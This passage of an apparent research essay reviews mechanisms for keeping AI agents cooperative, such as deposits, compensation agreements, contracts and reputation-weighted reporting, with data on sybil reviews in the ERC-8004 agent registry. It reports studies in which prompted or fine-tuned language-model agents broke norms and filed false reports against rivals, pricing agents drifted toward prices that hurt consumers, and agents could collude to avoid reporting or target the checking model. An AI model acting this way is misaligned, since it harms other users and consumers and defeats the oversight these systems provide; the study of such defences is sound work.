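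Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a trusted intermediary that certifies one name per person in each community, using encryption so that it can't tell which name belongs to whom. For software agents, the certificate would have to go to whoever runs them, because anyone can make thousands of copies of an agent. Deposits don't need lasting names, as long as the group holds the money long enough for violations to be discovered. But Friedman and Resnick point out that deciding who forfeits a deposit requires a central authority, which many internet users distrust.

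The ERC-8004 standard, which went live in January 2026, shows what can happen in a real system without these protections. It lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain for others to rate. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
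| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review (US cents) | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. This method could also flag unrelated people, such as customers of one currency exchange, so the true shares may be lower. Still, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study of the standard that also found many registrations but little real activity.

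### Agreements with compensation

Agents that may never meet again can agree in advance on the compensation for breaking a promise. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models such agreements in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator loses c and the other player gains b. Before playing, a proposer can pay ε to arrange a deal. If the other player accepts and then defects, it pays the proposer δ in compensation. If the other player declines, the two don't play.

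Proposers have two main rivals besides ordinary defectors. Fake committers accept the deal and defect anyway. Commitment free-riders keep any deal they accept but never pay to arrange one, and defect when nobody offers them a deal. From the model's payoffs, proposers are favoured over all of these when

ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

With b = 2 and c = 1, arranging a deal must cost less than 0.67. If it costs 0.4, the compensation must exceed 1.3.

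The compensation deters partners from breaking the deal, and only those who break it pay. The arrangement cost only burdens proposers, and free-riders thrive when it is too high. If proposers insist on splitting it, they can sustain deals with arrangement costs up to 2(b − c), three times the limit when they bear it alone. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* notes that ongoing agreements also help, because a single arrangement cost covers many rounds.

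Han and colleagues also compared these agreements with ordinary punishment. When the arrangement cost was low, punishers needed a penalty of about 14 to match the cooperation that proposers achieved, whereas the main simulations of agreements used compensation of only 4. Agreements also avoid punishing cooperators, since only a player who accepts a deal and then breaks it owes compensation.

The model assumes that someone makes defaulters pay. If victims collect only a quarter of the time, the compensation in the example has to rise from 1.3 to 5.2. Victims also gain from compensation, so in practice they would have a reason to allege violations that never happened. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where everyone knows who defected.

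### Promises that agents cannot break

Han and colleagues remark that costly commitments are unnecessary where players can easily recognise each other's intentions. Software can also make such commitments unnecessary, because a program can carry out an agreement whatever the agents later want.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. Without special rules, the models consistently defected. The experimenters then tried repeated play, access to other players' histories, a mediator that could play on an agent's behalf, and contracts that transferred money between players depending on what they did. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when agents faced a variety of partners.

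One of the dilemmas shows why contracts are so effective. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of nothing. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and if both cooperate, neither pays anything.

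When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the results, cooperation became more frequent under the new rules, whereas it becomes rarer in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a coloured board, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square. On most boards, at least one agent needed chips from the other. In one version, the agents negotiated which squares each would pay for, and a program then transferred the chips automatically. An agent without enough chips to keep its side of the deal scored zero for the whole game. Agents did better with contracts than with ordinary trading, though each model played only against a copy of itself.

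A promise is harder to verify when a program can't carry it out, such as a promise to give honest advice. ERC-8004 includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the blockchains they studied. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could use watermarks to prove which model they run. This would help only partly, because the same model can behave well or badly depending on its prompt.

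### When reporting has a price

Where no program can check a promise, the group depends on reports from its members. Writing a report takes effort and mostly benefits others, so members have a reason to leave it to someone else, a form of second-order free-riding. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, asked whether cooperation can survive this problem. In their model, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5. The recipient can then give up some payoff to report what the donor did, and a shared norm determines whether the donor's reputation becomes good or bad.

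Donors can also predict, with some errors, whether a recipient will report, which keeps recipients reporting. The successful donors help only recipients who have a good reputation and are likely to report, because they gain nothing from help that nobody reports. A recipient known for staying silent therefore gets less help. If all donors follow this rule and misjudge recipients a tenth of the time, then for a recipient with a good reputation, reporting raises the chance of getting help from about 10 per cent to 90 per cent. That increase is worth 4 to the recipient, far more than the 0.2 it gives up by reporting.

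Only two kinds of norm supported much cooperation. Under "stern judging", donors keep a good reputation by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, and any other choice gives them a bad reputation. "Simple standing" also lets donors help bad recipients without losing their good reputation. Stern judging did best, and some cooperation survived even when a report cost 20 per cent as much as helping and donors misjudged recipients about 10 per cent of the time. Simpler norms, such as giving a good reputation to anyone who helps, left cooperation below 20 per cent.

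In the 2018 model by Santos and colleagues, raising the cost of reporting always reduced cooperation, so they recommend making reports easy to file and publicising who files them. Xiong and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for ERC-8004, a cost for reviewers that rises with their influence. The recommendations differ because the 2018 model assumes that every report is true. One of Xiong and colleagues' suggestions would suit both cases. Reviewers would put up a stake and lose it only after a successful dispute, which would penalise false reports while keeping the cost of honest ones low.

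### Defending a reporting system

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested several ways of discouraging false reports without penalizing true ones. Language-model agents competed for 15 rounds in one of three simulated environments, where they marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each environment had norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and agents could report violations. An agent earned nothing more after the system removed it.

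Half of the agents in each group were "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code. Others had one of three prompts, ranging from a simple instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse reporting. Bad agents broke the norms more often, and many misused the reporting system against competitors. Some of the fine-tuned agents misused reporting even though nobody had trained or told them to.

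Two of the five rules that Ye and Steinhardt compared give each reporter a reputation. An agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

so a newcomer starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reputation adds to a suspicion score for the target. A small language model checks the target once this score reaches 2/3, and the system removes the target if the check confirms a violation. A newcomer's report is therefore enough to start a check, but an agent that often files false reports needs others to agree with it or must report the same target repeatedly.

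The formula lets an agent with a mixed record keep a fair amount of influence. The stricter rule triples the weight of false reports and makes each one count more than the last, so f false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f). The table shows an agent with two valid and four false reports. It also includes an intermediate rule the researchers considered, which triples the weight without escalation.

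| How false reports count | Reputation | Such reports needed to start a check | Long-run reputation if half of its reports are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally | 4/9 = 0.44 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three times as much | 4/17 = 0.24 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Three times as much, and escalating | 4/35 = 0.11 | 6 | 0 |

The three environments and four kinds of bad agent made 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A rule that removed agents at random would score 1.

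| Rule | Settings where it did best | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove anyone reported | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove anyone who files a false report | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation with equal weights | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating weights | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt favour the escalating rule, which came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never did badly. It used less checking than the second rule in eight of those 11. But simpler rules won eight of the 12 settings. Removing false reporters did best in five of the six settings where the bad agents' prompts hinted at or demanded misuse, because agents that file many false reports are soon removed. By my calculation, its average over all 12 settings was slightly higher than the escalating rule's, at 3.0 against 2.8.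 However, it removes good agents for a single honest mistake or an error by the checker, and it did worse than chance with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment.

So the escalating rule is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect, but I would hesitate to use it unchanged in a system that runs for years. An honest agent that gets 2 per cent of its reports wrong has a reputation of 0.91 after 100 reports, 0.61 after 1,000, which is lower than a newcomer's, and 0.14 after 10,000. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter, but a longer-lived system would probably have to let old mistakes expire.

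The simulations also had a fixed population. If agents could easily return under new names, one with a reputation of 0.11 would be back at 0.67 at once, so the rule needs some protection against agents changing identities. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a sophisticated adversary might target the checking model directly. They also tried only one penalty, removal. Removing the right agents protects a group even from those that don't care about penalties. Their scores measure whether the right agents were removed, but not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

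### Which proposals have been tested

Other proposals combine deposits, lasting identities and reputation. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (2025) proposes tokens that record an agent's reputation and serve as its deposit. The required deposit would depend on how reliable the agent had been, and a human panel could review contested penalties. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) suggests barring agents that lose their whole deposit until they put up a new one and possibly pass another vetting. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time. Unlike the useless calculation, these would be a small burden on a compliant agent, because it would get the computing time back. The paper leaves the detailed design to future work.

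Most of these proposals include deposits, but there seems to be little evidence of how AI agents respond to them. The closest thing to a test is Wyse and colleagues' game, in which an agent loses its whole score if it can't deliver. Researchers have tested contracts, mediators and reporting rules on language models, but only in simulations. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares commitment mechanisms in simulated bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding, and finds that their effectiveness differs between the three. A large real-world trial of ERC-8004 shows mainly that open registration and free-form reviews are not enough.

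### Small budgets, bad norms and collusion

Deposits could exclude agents whose operators have little money. Setting each deposit according to how much the agent could steal on that job would reduce this problem, because a new agent could start with small jobs and work up. With the detection and error rates used above, a job on which an agent could steal 1 would still require a deposit of about 4.3. If the group caught 80 per cent of violators, 1.3 would be enough.

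*The Agent Economy* proposes that agents without money pledge their reputation instead. This could work for an established agent, but a newcomer has no reputation to pledge, and an agent that can easily change its name has less to lose if its reputation is damaged.

A more worrying objection is that all these mechanisms, like punishment, enforce bad norms as readily as good ones. Suppose the two players who signed the contract are sellers, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. The same payment of 1.5 would hold a cartel together at their customers' expense. Ye and Steinhardt cite a study in which pricing agents that competed for profit settled on prices that harmed consumers even without such a contract. A human panel that reviews contested penalties wouldn't help much, because neither seller has a reason to contest the arrangement. Customers or a regulator would need a way to challenge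 the rule itself.

Group members can also collude by agreeing not to report each other's violations. If this lowers the chance of catching a violator from 25 to 5 per cent, the deposit in the first example has to rise from 43.5 to 333, and an honest agent then loses an average of 6.7 to mistaken penalties, instead of 0.87. If the chance falls to 2 per cent, violators lose their deposits no more often than honest agents do, so no deposit is large enough to deter violations.

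Random checks that don't depend on reports would limit the damage. Several checkers run by different organisations, which the 2025 tokenization proposal recommends, would also help. Two checkers that each catch a quarter of violations would together catch 44 per cent if their errors were independent. But if both run on the same language model, the second may catch nothing that the first misses.
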